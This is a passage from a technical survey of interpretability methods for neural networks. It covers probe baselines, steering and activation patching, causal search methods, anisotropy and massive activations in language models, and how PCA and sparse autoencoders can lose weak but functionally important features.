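Control tasks are still in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applied the original method to parts of speech, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the way to put a probe's accuracy in context. Many recent studies also use controls designed for a specific suspected shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning recovered it more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat these controls, by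 an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

A baseline is informative only if it could have scored well. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested whether video models encode that they have seen enough of a clip to answer a question. At the final text position, the input to the first layer is the same token at every moment of the clip, so a probe there must score exactly 0.5, which checks the code but provides no evidence about the model. The study's harder baselines were the elapsed time and a probe given only brightness, contrast and motion, which scored between 0.58 and 0.66. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes on all five models easily beat a shuffled-label baseline, which stayed near chance. A classifier given only the words of each scenario was a harder baseline, and the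 study reports a lead over it across most layers for only the three largest models.

Another useful baseline is an untrained copy of the network. In the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, a linear probe could read the easy feature almost perfectly before any training. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a feature that is easy to read from the input often remains easy to read several layers later. A similar score on the trained network would therefore not show what training had added. It also would not show that the feature is unused, because the trained networks did output it.

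If a probe beats good baselines, the part of the model being probed contains information about the feature, or about something closely correlated with it, in a form the probe can read. Otherwise, something else could explain the probe's accuracy, and we still don't know whether the model represents the feature.

### Why a successful probe does not show use

Networks also retain information that their task never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some networks only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the networks for tense, using other sentences in both tenses. In one architecture, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% on a network trained only on the past tense and 82.9% on a network trained on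 a mixture of tenses. Guessing would give 50%.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which already encoded tense from earlier training. When Ravichander and colleagues used random initial vectors, accuracy fell to about 63% for both networks, still above chance. They also trained networks on strings of letters in which the letter "c" appeared at random and had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect whether a string contained a "c". Networks with fewer units retained less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that large networks keep some of it simply because they have spare capacity.

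Even when a model uses something related to the feature, the probe may rely on different signals. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness on the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds activations from a large dictionary of directions, and ranked the dictionary entries by their importance to the probe and to the model. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Removing entries important to both flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing equally many that were important only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The entries specific to the probe mainly affected the probe's reading. Separating the two groups required an intervention, because the probe's weights alone don't distinguish them.

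### Steering with a difference vector

The simplest intervention adds a fixed vector to the activations. Consider again the layer $h = 3s\,u + t\,v$, where $s = \pm 1$ is the subject's number and $t = \pm 1$ indicates whether the sentence is a question. The average vectors for questions and statements differ by $2v$. Adding this difference to a statement, for which $t = -1$, gives

$$(3s\,u - v) + 2v = 3s\,u + v$$

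which is exactly the vector for a question with the same subject number. Changing singular to plural in the same way requires $6u$, a shift of 6 units instead of 2. A readout with its threshold halfway between the two averages would flip a little sooner, after shifts of just over 1 and 3 units, but the ratio is the same.

Lampinen and colleagues ran the corresponding experiment on one of their trained MLPs. For each feature, they computed the difference between the activation patterns that the regression predicted with the feature present and with it absent. They then added multiples of this difference to the activations for every test input, or subtracted them. Shifting the activations along either feature's direction could flip all of that feature's labels without changing the other's, although extremely large shifts along the hard feature's direction also changed easy labels. The hard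 labels flipped after much smaller shifts.

The size of the push follows from feature strength. For a feature whose two values are equally common, the formula in the previous section gives

$$\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_0 \rVert = 2\sqrt{R^2_f \times \text{total variance}}$$

If the easy feature explains 50% of the variance and the hard one 5%, the easy feature's difference vector is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as long. Equally large pushes to both would therefore make the hard feature look more influential, while ranking them by variance would put the easy feature first, even though their roles are equal. A fairer comparison scales each push to the length of that feature's own difference vector.

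A successful push shows that changing the activations along this direction is enough to change the output. The result is more convincing if other outputs stay the same and a push of the same size in a random direction has no effect. Features are often correlated in natural text, so a difference vector may contain several of them. For example, if the questions in the sample are shorter than the statements, the push may also change the encoded sentence length.

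An unsuccessful push is harder to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly in trials where a language model gave a rival answer, but small pushes along the readout's direction had no consistent effect on the answers. The largest push was 8.6% of the typical length of the activation vector. The model had also already answered every one of these trials falsely, so the test could not have detected a push that made it less truthful. The researchers also ran a version that chose the push's sign using the correct answer, because a fixed push might help in some trials and hurt in others.

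### Replacing and removing activations

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with the one it produces on another input. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with subject-verb agreement. The analyst runs the model on "The managers" and saves one component's activation. The analyst then runs the model on "The manager", overwrites that component's activation with the saved one, and measures how far the output moves from "is" towards "are". The component really produces the inserted value on the other input, but the combination with the rest of the network may still be unusual.

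Patching can also be limited to a direction. *Causal Tongue-Tie* uses two such operations, which for a direction $v$ of length one are

$$h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v \qquad\text{and}\qquad h' = h - (v\cdot h)\,v + (v\cdot h_{\text{other}})\,v$$

The first removes everything along $v$ to test whether the output depends on that information. The second replaces it with the value from another input, $h_{\text{other}}$, to test whether the output changes to match. In the layer above, removing $v$ would make questions and statements indistinguishable but leave subject number intact.

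### Backup mechanisms and indirect effects

Both kinds of test can mislead when a model can reach the same answer in more than one way. Suppose a model stores subject number in two places, as $a$ and $b$, and chooses the plural verb whenever $a + b > 0$. For a plural subject, $a = b = 1$. If an analyst removes the first copy by setting $a = 0$, the sum is still 1 and the verb stays plural, which wrongly suggests that the first copy is irrelevant. If the analyst instead sets $a = -3$, the sum becomes $-2$ and the verb changes, which wrongly suggests that the first copy decides the verb by itself.

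Mueller discusses the first error as a general weakness of counterfactual tests, which count something as a cause only if the effect would have been different without it. When several causes are each sufficient, removing one changes nothing. Lampinen and colleagues warn of the second error, which they call *causal preemption*. A strong intervention on one mechanism can overwhelm the contributions of the others, and researchers may believe they have found the only mechanism. Keeping interventions within the range of natural activations and changing several candidates together can help, but only with candidates the analyst already knows about.

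Mueller's other objection is that changing a component may not change the output, even when that component affects a second one that affects the output. He gives the example of a hiker who ducks to avoid a falling boulder. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but the hiker would also have lived if no boulder had fallen. Tests that measure only the final output can therefore miss parts of a computation.

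Mueller shows this with Pythia 70M, a small language model that can continue a numbered list. A previous analysis had found a component in its fourth layer that promotes the next number, but no components in earlier layers that fed into it. Mueller repeated the analysis using that component's activation, rather than the predicted word, as the outcome. He found a chain in which components that detect particular numbers feed into ones that detect sequences of numbers, which in turn feed into ones that detect increasing sequences.

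### Searching for directions that have an effect

Researchers can search directly for a direction that has the desired effect, instead of testing one that a probe or a regression suggested. *Distributed alignment search* starts with a hypothesised algorithm, such as "find the subject's number, then choose the verb". It then trains a rotation of the activations so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates between two inputs changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The success rate is the share of swaps after which the model's output matches the algorithm's.

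The result depends heavily on which transformations the search allows. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that unrestricted nonlinear transformations can match any network perfectly to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, if the activations still distinguish all the inputs, a flexible enough transformation can compute the answer and then produce activations that make the later layers output it. They also tested language models with random weights on sentences such as "After Ann and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to", where the answer is "Ann". The search reached a 100% success rate even though the models could not do the task. Simpler transformations were enough as training progressed, so the complexity of the transformation does give some information about the model. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled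 way to decide how much complexity to allow.

They argue that the problem does not arise with linear transformations. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, disagree, citing earlier work in which linear searches produced substantial effects in untrained models. The two positions are partly compatible, because the proof concerns perfect matches to arbitrary algorithms. A linear map generally can't provide such a match, but a search over thousands of dimensions can still find a direction that happens to change the output as intended. Restricting the search to linear maps therefore reduces the problem, but an untrained baseline is still needed.

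*CausalGym* (2024) benchmarked such methods on linguistic tasks and reported impressive results for distributed alignment search. It also adapted control tasks to interventions. If a search can make the model produce arbitrary, unrelated words just as easily, its success on the real task is weak evidence. According to Rozner and Shain, the benchmark's appendix shows that after correcting for this, the search was on average less selective than methods that do not optimise for the effect, including taking the difference between two averages.

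Rozner and Shain's alternative tests a model without searching its activations. They train the model briefly on one altered example, such as "A glam quacks" in place of "A duck quacks", and measure where else "glam" becomes more likely. If it replaces "duck" in sentences about the bird but not in sentences about food, the model distinguishes the two meanings. In one test, they checked whether changes to words like "teacher" spread to similar words but not to words like "taller". The score for separating the two groups was 0.89 for the trained RoBERTa-large model and 0.52 for an untrained copy, where chance is 0.5. The method is less prone to finding structure that isn't there, but it doesn't show how the activations encode the distinction or how to steer it.

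### Partial and complete understanding

A well-controlled intervention still has value despite these problems. When Lampinen and colleagues flipped the easy labels, they showed that the easy feature's representation affects the output, and finding a second feature later would not change that. But the experiment would be weak evidence that the network computes only the easy feature.

The methods researchers use to pick candidate features favour strong signals. Testing every candidate can remove false ones but cannot add any that were missed. Lampinen and colleagues compare the likely result to searching under a streetlight. A whole field may concentrate on signals that are easy to detect, and the problem gets worse if these are also the easiest to interpret.

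They recommend starting from behaviour instead. In the MLP, an analyst who knew only about the easy feature could still see that the network has two outputs, and that pushing along the easy direction never changes the second. Something else must control the second output, so the analyst could look for activity that predicts it, even if that activity has little variance. One good intervention can show that a feature matters, but an analyst who claims that the list of features is complete must account for all the behaviour in question. A language model has far too many possible outputs to inventory completely, so the analyst can at best test the known features across many varied situations and look for behaviour that they fail to explain.

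### When a probe finds nothing

Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one. *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* similarly calls decodability necessary but not sufficient for a causal role. Both positions are reasonable only if the probe can read the feature in whatever form the network stores it.

The hard feature in the MLP experiment, which is 1 when an odd number of four inputs are 1, is a counterexample. A linear probe on the inputs would do no better than chance, even though the inputs completely determine the feature and the network uses them to compute it. A more powerful probe could succeed, but it might do so by computing the feature itself, which is the problem control tasks were meant to expose.

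Homomorphic encryption shows how far this can go. In a simplified version of a scheme that van Dijk, Gentry and colleagues published in 2010, the key is a secret odd number $p$. To encrypt a bit $m$, one picks random whole numbers $r$ and $q$, with $r$ small, and computes

$$c = m + 2r + pq$$

To decrypt a number $c$, one divides it by the key $p$ and checks whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). With $p = 101$, the bits 1, 1, 0 and 1 might be encrypted as 714, 407, 509 and 918. Without the key, these numbers don't reveal the bits, and knowing whether each number is odd or even doesn't help. Their sum is 2,548, which leaves a remainder of 23 after division by 101. Since 23 is odd, the sum decrypts to 1, the correct value of the hard feature for these four bits. Someone without the key can therefore compute the feature in encrypted form by adding the numbers, without being able to read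 the inputs or the answer. With a realistically large key, a linear probe trained on such numbers would not recover the bits or the feature.

The example also shows why encryption requires so much computation. Multiplying encrypted bits should give 1 only if all of them are 1, but it also multiplies the random parts. For the four numbers above, the small parts $m + 2r$ are 7, 3, 4 and 9, and their product is 756. That is larger than the key and leaves a remainder of 49, so decryption gives 1 when the correct answer is 0. Practical schemes need enormous numbers or repeated extra steps to prevent such errors. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this kind of extra computation may push trained networks towards simpler formats. Ordinary training also doesn't reward a network for hiding its intermediate results from its own later computations. Encryption therefore proves that a system can use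 information no ordinary probe would find, but it is weak evidence of how often trained networks do so.

What a failed probe shows also depends on the layer. In a language model's last layer, the scores for "is" and "are" are both weighted sums of the rescaled activations, and so is the difference between them. If the model reliably chooses the right verb, that difference is already a linear readout of subject number, so a probe that fails there probably had too little data or poor training. In a middle layer, a probe can also fail because the model has not computed the feature yet, holds it at another token, or stores it in a nonlinear form. For example, probes failed in the middle layers of the image models that counted objects, but swaps there changed the answer.

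## Simplifying a language model's activations without losing what matters

To find new features to test, researchers first have to reduce the thousands of activations at each token to something manageable. They may keep only the top principal components or train a sparse autoencoder. Both methods normally keep whatever contributes most to the squared size of the activations, and in a pretrained language model much of that has little to do with what the text means.

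### What dominates the activations

The most common measure of how alike two activation vectors are is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(h,h') = \frac{h\cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. If a model's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would score about 0. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) found that random words score about 0.6 on average in layers 2 to 8 of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and almost 1 in its last layer. This uneven spread, called *anisotropy*, makes raw similarities hard to interpret. For example, if random words score 0.99, a score of 0.95 between two occurrences of the same word means the model separates them strongly.

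A large shared mean can produce such scores by itself. If every vector contains the same component of length $m$, plus variation with total variance $V$ that is independent between words, the average cosine is roughly $m^2/(m^2+V)$. The layer $h = 3s\,u + t\,v$ from the earlier sections has $V = 10$, so adding a constant component of length 10 raises its average cosine from 0 to 0.91. Two sentences that differ in both features still have a cosine of 0.82.

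Recent models are anisotropic too, though to very different degrees. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models and found average similarities between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers they compared. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that among the embedding spaces of six recent large models, GPT-OSS-120B's was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic.

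In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced the effect to a few dimensions (single positions in the activation vector). Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could measure each dimension's contribution. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97% of the average similarity between random tokens. In two layers of XLNet, another early transformer, a single dimension accounted for at least 99%.

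A dimension with a large but constant value raises all similarities without changing which pairs look most alike. But the "rogue dimensions" had large values that also varied widely, so they affected the ranking too. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones.

They then set dimensions to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a dimension's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) cites other work in which removing outlier dimensions hurt BERT. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference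 Direction* (2026) recounts a finding that outlier dimensions in the last layer add a constant amount to the scores of frequent tokens.

### Massive activations

Some activations are extreme only at particular tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that up to four activations per text in the middle layers of Meta's LLaMA2-7B were far larger than the rest. The largest was around 2,000, while the median was about 0.2. They always occurred in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Outlier dimensions, by contrast, are large at many tokens, and in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B none of them contained these massive activations.

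A rough calculation shows what this does to the variance. The two largest values in LLaMA2-7B average about 2,557 and −1,507. If both occur at one token in a passage of 4,096, they contribute a variance of

$$\frac{2557^2 + 1507^2}{4096} \approx 2150.$$

The model has 4,096 dimensions, and an ordinary activation has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so the ordinary activations together contribute roughly $4096 \cdot 0.25 = 1024$ to the variance. One token in four thousand would account for two thirds of the variance, and one in every 20-token sentence would account for more than 99%.

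The model's accuracy depends on these activations, but hardly on how they vary between texts. Setting the four activations to zero in one layer reduced LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on a set of tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting them to their average values instead gave 68.94%, even though the largest one normally varies between texts with a standard deviation of 141, hundreds of times that of an ordinary activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the activations act as biases, constants that the model adds regardless of the input.

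Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on more models. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. These are some of their results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,440.82 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
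| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Some models collapse without their massive activations, while others barely change. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator that separates the two groups. An analyst therefore can't tell from an activation's size whether the model depends on it, even when it is a thousand times larger than its neighbours.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how the values arise in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks add them, the following layers carry them along, and a few late blocks add similar values with the opposite sign. In an affected dimension $k$, the early feed-forward block outputs approximately

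$$\lambda_k\,(r\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

where $\tilde h$ is the rescaled input, $\lambda_k$ is a large constant, and $r$ is a direction that all the affected dimensions share. A token whose input lines up with $r$ triggers all of them at once, in nearly fixed proportions. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, report that a single input channel to this block controls whether it happens. The choice of layer therefore matters a great deal, because the same model may have massive activations in layer 20 and none in its last layer.

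Massive activations remain common. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found them in 20 of 24 recent open models, counting an activation as massive if it exceeded 100 and was more than 1,000 times the median for its token. The largest activation in each model ranged from 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to about 700,000 in Gemma3-27B. Three of the four models without massive activations were Qwen3.5 models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that changing how a model rescales its vectors can suppress massive activations without worsening its predictions, so they may be a by-product of common design choices that future models might not share.

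### Word frequency and position

Word frequency distorts similarity less dramatically. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences. The researchers classified a pair as "same" if the cosine between BERT's two vectors for the word exceeded 0.8, the threshold that worked best on training examples. For the most frequent tenth of the words, the experts labelled 54% of pairs as "same", but the cosine rule classified only 25% that way.

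Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT's vectors for a frequent word are more spread out. For each of 39,621 words, they took ten occurrences and computed the radius of the smallest sphere containing all the vectors. The radius had a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. Frequent words also tend to have more meanings, but frequency still helped predict the radius after the researchers accounted for that. Simply adding frequency to a regression that predicted human similarity ratings didn't solve the problem, since it raised the explained variance only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

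A token's position affects its activations. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rogue dimensions in all their models responded strongly to full stops, to the first position in the text, or to both. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average similarity between two tokens in first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.62 between tokens elsewhere. Comparing first words with later words would therefore mostly measure position. This position effect also complicates predictions of brain recordings.

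### Centring and standardising

*Centring* subtracts the average vector from every vector. In the example with a constant component of length 10, this removes the constant exactly. The cosine between two sentences that differ in both features drops from 0.82 to −1, and the average returns to 0.

But centring doesn't change how much each dimension varies, so it can't help with one that varies too much. Timkey and van Schijndel compared similarities between word vectors with human judgements of the same word pairs. Subtracting the mean improved the agreement in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions with very high variance still determined the result.

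Average cosine is also a poor warning sign for this second problem. In the study by Holmström and colleagues, random vectors had an average cosine of 0.99 in both OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B, but capturing 98% of the variance took 3,477 principal components in OPT-6.7B and only two in Qwen3-8B. Both models have a large shared direction, but only in Qwen3-8B does the variance also lie almost entirely along it.

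The analyst also has to decide which average to subtract. In a multilingual dataset, subtracting the overall mean keeps the differences between languages, while subtracting each language's own mean removes them, which helps when comparing meanings across languages but would make a probe for language fail. Centring is a step in an analysis and is not safe to apply while the model runs, because deleting the average from the activations at that point is close to the "set to zero" test that ruined LLaMA-3.2-3B.

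*Standardising* also divides each dimension by its standard deviation:

$$z_i = \frac{h_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension $i$. Of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel compared, this one most consistently brought similarities closest to human judgements. Earlier studies had found that the last layers represent word meaning poorly, but after standardisation these layers matched human judgements about as well as the middle layers, and sometimes better.

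Whether standardising helps with a weak feature depends on how the feature is spread over the dimensions. Take $h = 3s\,u + t\,v$ again. If $u$ and $v$ each coincide with one dimension, standardising divides the first by 3 and leaves the second alone, so both features end up with half the variance. Now suppose that both features are spread over the same two dimensions:

$$h_1 = \frac{3s + t}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{3s - t}{\sqrt2}$$

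Each dimension has a variance of 5. Standardising divides both by $\sqrt5$, and the ratio between the features stays at nine to one.

*Whitening* avoids this by rescaling the principal components instead of the original dimensions, so that each component has a variance of 1. But it gives noise the same weight as everything else. In a layer with two meaningful directions and 998 directions of faint noise, each meaningful direction would have only a thousandth of the total variance after whitening.

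Massive activations can make standardising counterproductive. In LLaMA2-7B, a value of 2,557 at one token in 4,096 gives its dimension a standard deviation of about 40. Dividing by 40 shrinks the ordinary variation in that dimension from 0.5 to 0.0125, which nearly removes the dimension for every other token. Leaving out the affected tokens before computing the averages avoids the problem.

Another option is to compare the ranks of the activations instead of their values, so that it doesn't matter how far the largest one exceeds the rest. Ranking improved agreement with human judgements in every layer that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, though often by less than standardising did. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* likewise found that rank-based measures, and ones that add up absolute rather than squared differences, beat cosine on models in which a few coordinates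 dominate. However, ranking discards the distances between values, which may also carry information.

### Keeping the top principal components

Suppose a layer encodes five easy features with amplitude 3 and one hard feature with amplitude 1, all independent and with two equally common values:

$$h = 3\,(s_1u_1 + s_2u_2 + s_3u_3 + s_4u_4 + s_5u_5) + t\,v$$

The directions are perpendicular and have length one. Each of the five easy features contributes a variance of 9 and the hard one contributes 1, for a total of 46. The first five principal components are the easy directions (or some rotation of them, since their variances are equal). The sixth is the hard direction, with $1/46$, or 2.2%, of the variance.

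An analyst who keeps enough components to explain 95% of the variance will keep five, which explain 97.8% but contain no information about $t$. If the model has a separate output for each feature, five outputs remain perfect and the sixth falls to chance. The average accuracy is then 91.7%, so a single overall score could also hide the loss. A threshold of 98% would be just high enough to keep the hard feature here, but with one more easy feature the first six components would explain $54/55$ of the variance, or 98.2%, and the hard feature would be lost again. No fixed percentage is safe, because a feature's share of the variance depends on what else the layer contains.

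Lampinen and colleagues ran this test on one of their trained MLPs. When they kept only two principal components, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. Dropping the top components instead had the opposite effect, and the hard feature survived better. In networks trained on more easy features, the hard feature appeared in later components. t-SNE, a nonlinear method that places points near their closest neighbours, showed the hard feature somewhat better when there was one easy feature, but failed in a similar way with several.

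Holmström and colleagues found a similar failure in pretrained language models. They examined a published score for how far a model shares its representations across languages. The score keeps the components that hold 98% of the variance, then fits a statistical model to each language's tokens and counts how many tokens fit another language better than their own. A high count is supposed to mean that the model represents the languages the same way.

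In every model with a high score, two components out of 1,024 to 5,120 dimensions were enough to reach 98%. The researchers trained one probe to tell ten languages apart from the components kept for the score, and another to do so from everything discarded. In the layers with high scores, the first probe was at chance, while the second was 96 to 99% accurate. This was true of 19 to 23 consecutive layers in Qwen3 models. The languages looked identical only because the simplification had removed the information that distinguishes them.

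The score also failed to distinguish two models that performed differently. XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model whose activation variance is spread over many components, and OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English, both scored 0.03. Yet XGLM was much better at applying what it had learned from English examples to other languages, averaging 0.55 over five tasks against OPT's 0.41.

Massive activations may explain why two components hold so much of the variance. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that reducing the size of a massive activation raised the representations' entropy, which is low when a few directions hold most of the variance. Holmström and colleagues found that the most anisotropic model families in their study, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the best at transferring between languages. They don't conclude that the concentration harms the models.

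### Simplified models on harder inputs

If a simplified layer can be put back into the model, the analyst can compare the model's outputs with the original's. This is a better test than variance, but the result depends on the inputs. Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, simplified transformers they had trained on tasks such as processing nested brackets. One method kept only the top principal components of the keys and queries, the vectors that an attention block compares to determine which tokens to take information from. On data like the training data, the simplified versions behaved like the originals. On harder test sets they matched less well. In some cases the simplified version failed where the original succeeded, and in others it generalised better than the original, so it may misrepresent a model's weaknesses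 as well as its strengths.

This pattern would appear if the original model rarely used a weak feature. Suppose an easy feature determines the answer for 98% of familiar inputs and a hard feature is needed for the other 2%. A simplified model that has lost the hard feature, and guesses between two answers when that feature is needed, will agree with the original on $98 + 1 = 99\%$ of familiar inputs. On a test set where every input needs the hard feature, agreement falls to 50%. Lampinen and colleagues propose this kind of explanation for the results of Friedman and colleagues, but did not test it on the same models. Another possible cause is that the harder inputs move activations in directions that varied little on the familiar ones, without any single hard feature being responsible.

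### Sparse autoencoders

Principal components have another limitation. They are perpendicular, so there can't be more of them than there are dimensions. A language model may represent far more features than that by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which works as long as few are active at once. This idea, known as *superposition*, is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list $f$ of mostly inactive entries and then rebuilds the vector from it:

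$$f = \operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one direction in the dictionary, and its entry in $f$ is the amount of that direction to add. Researchers then look at the texts that activate an entry and try to name the feature it stands for. Training minimises the average of

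$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f)$$

where $S(f)$ penalises activity, either by adding up the entries or by counting the active ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Lampinen and colleagues point out that the first term again rewards reconstructing whatever has high variance. This can remove a weak feature, as the layer with six features shows. Suppose each feature has its own dictionary entry, which is active for one of the feature's two values, and the penalty is 4 for each active entry. Each entry is active half of the time, so it adds 2 to the loss on average. An easy feature's entry more than offsets this by reducing the squared error by 9, but the hard feature's entry reduces it by only 1, so the total loss is lower without it. The best autoencoder of this form reconstructs 97.8% of the variance, but the output that depends on $t$ falls to chance.

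With a penalty below 2, the autoencoder would keep the hard feature. The argument therefore predicts which features disappear first as the penalty increases, but it doesn't show that any particular autoencoder has lost one.

Massive activations skew the same loss further. An error of 1% in a value of 2,557 adds about 650 to the squared error at that token, more than half the variance of all the ordinary activations in the rough calculation above. Unless researchers exclude or rescale such tokens, the loss strongly rewards reproducing a near-constant value exactly.

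### How well the dictionaries hold up

Evaluations of autoencoders on real language models show that they lose information the model uses. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an autoencoder with a dictionary of 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4. When they replaced the activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

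The missing part doesn't necessarily consist of weak features. Gurnee (2024) found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed GPT-2's predictions much more than a random error of the same length, which would make sense if the autoencoder had dropped small but important signals. But when Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared the reconstruction errors with perturbations that better reflect how activations naturally vary, the errors no longer had an unusually large effect. Random errors are a weak baseline because most directions in a high-dimensional space hardly affect the output.

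Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) studied these errors in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its size. Much of what the dictionary misses is therefore systematic. The errors could come from many weak features, but also from features that don't fit the assumption that each feature is a separate direction that is either active or not.

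The sparsity penalty also causes problems unrelated to weak features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for entries that detect a word's first letter. They found entries that seemed to mean "starts with S" but failed to respond to particular words, such as "short". An entry specific to that word represented its first letter instead. The loss encourages this *absorption* because using two entries for "short", one for the word and one for its first letter, incurs the penalty twice. If the entry for the word also contains the direction for the letter, that entry alone gives an equally good reconstruction. An analyst who names the first entry "starts with S" will then be wrong about some words that start with S, and a low reconstruction error won't reveal the mistake.

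The dictionary also depends on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For an autoencoder with about 131,000 entries, trained on a feed-forward block of Llama 3 8B, only around 30% of the entries had a counterpart in the others. The entries without a counterpart may still describe something real, since there can be several useful ways to divide up the same activity. But one dictionary is not a complete list of the model's features, which matters for studies that rely on such lists, like the one by Tiwari and colleagues on the truthfulness probe.

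A more direct test of the argument about weak features would use a network whose features are known in advance. Researchers could train autoencoders on the MLPs that compute one easy and one hard feature, increase the penalty step by step, and check whether the hard output fails first.

### Training on the output

One reply is to change what the autoencoder has to preserve. In the layer with six features, let the model compute each output with a linear readout that returns the feature's value, $\tfrac13 u_i\cdot h$ for an easy feature and $v\cdot h$ for the hard one. Collect these readouts in a matrix $R$ and replace the squared error with

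$$\lVert R(h - \hat h)\rVert^2$$

Dropping an easy feature now increases the loss by $\tfrac19\cdot 9 = 1$, the same as dropping the hard one, so the loss now depends on a feature's contribution to the outputs rather than its strength.

Although a language model's output is a nonlinear function of a middle layer's activations, one can run the rest of the model on the reconstructed activations and compare the predictions. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Dan Braun and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on GPT-2 to keep the predicted probabilities close to the originals. Compared with standard autoencoders, these preserved more of the model's performance with fewer active entries per token and a smaller dictionary, and their entries were no harder to interpret. Because a reconstruction could produce the right prediction through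 different computations in the later layers, the researchers also tested a version that penalises errors in those layers, and it kept most of the advantage.

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo et al., 2024) uses a method that needs less computation. Its autoencoder selects which entries to activate partly by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in each activation would affect the model's output. Its reconstructions preserved the model's performance better than those of comparable standard autoencoders.

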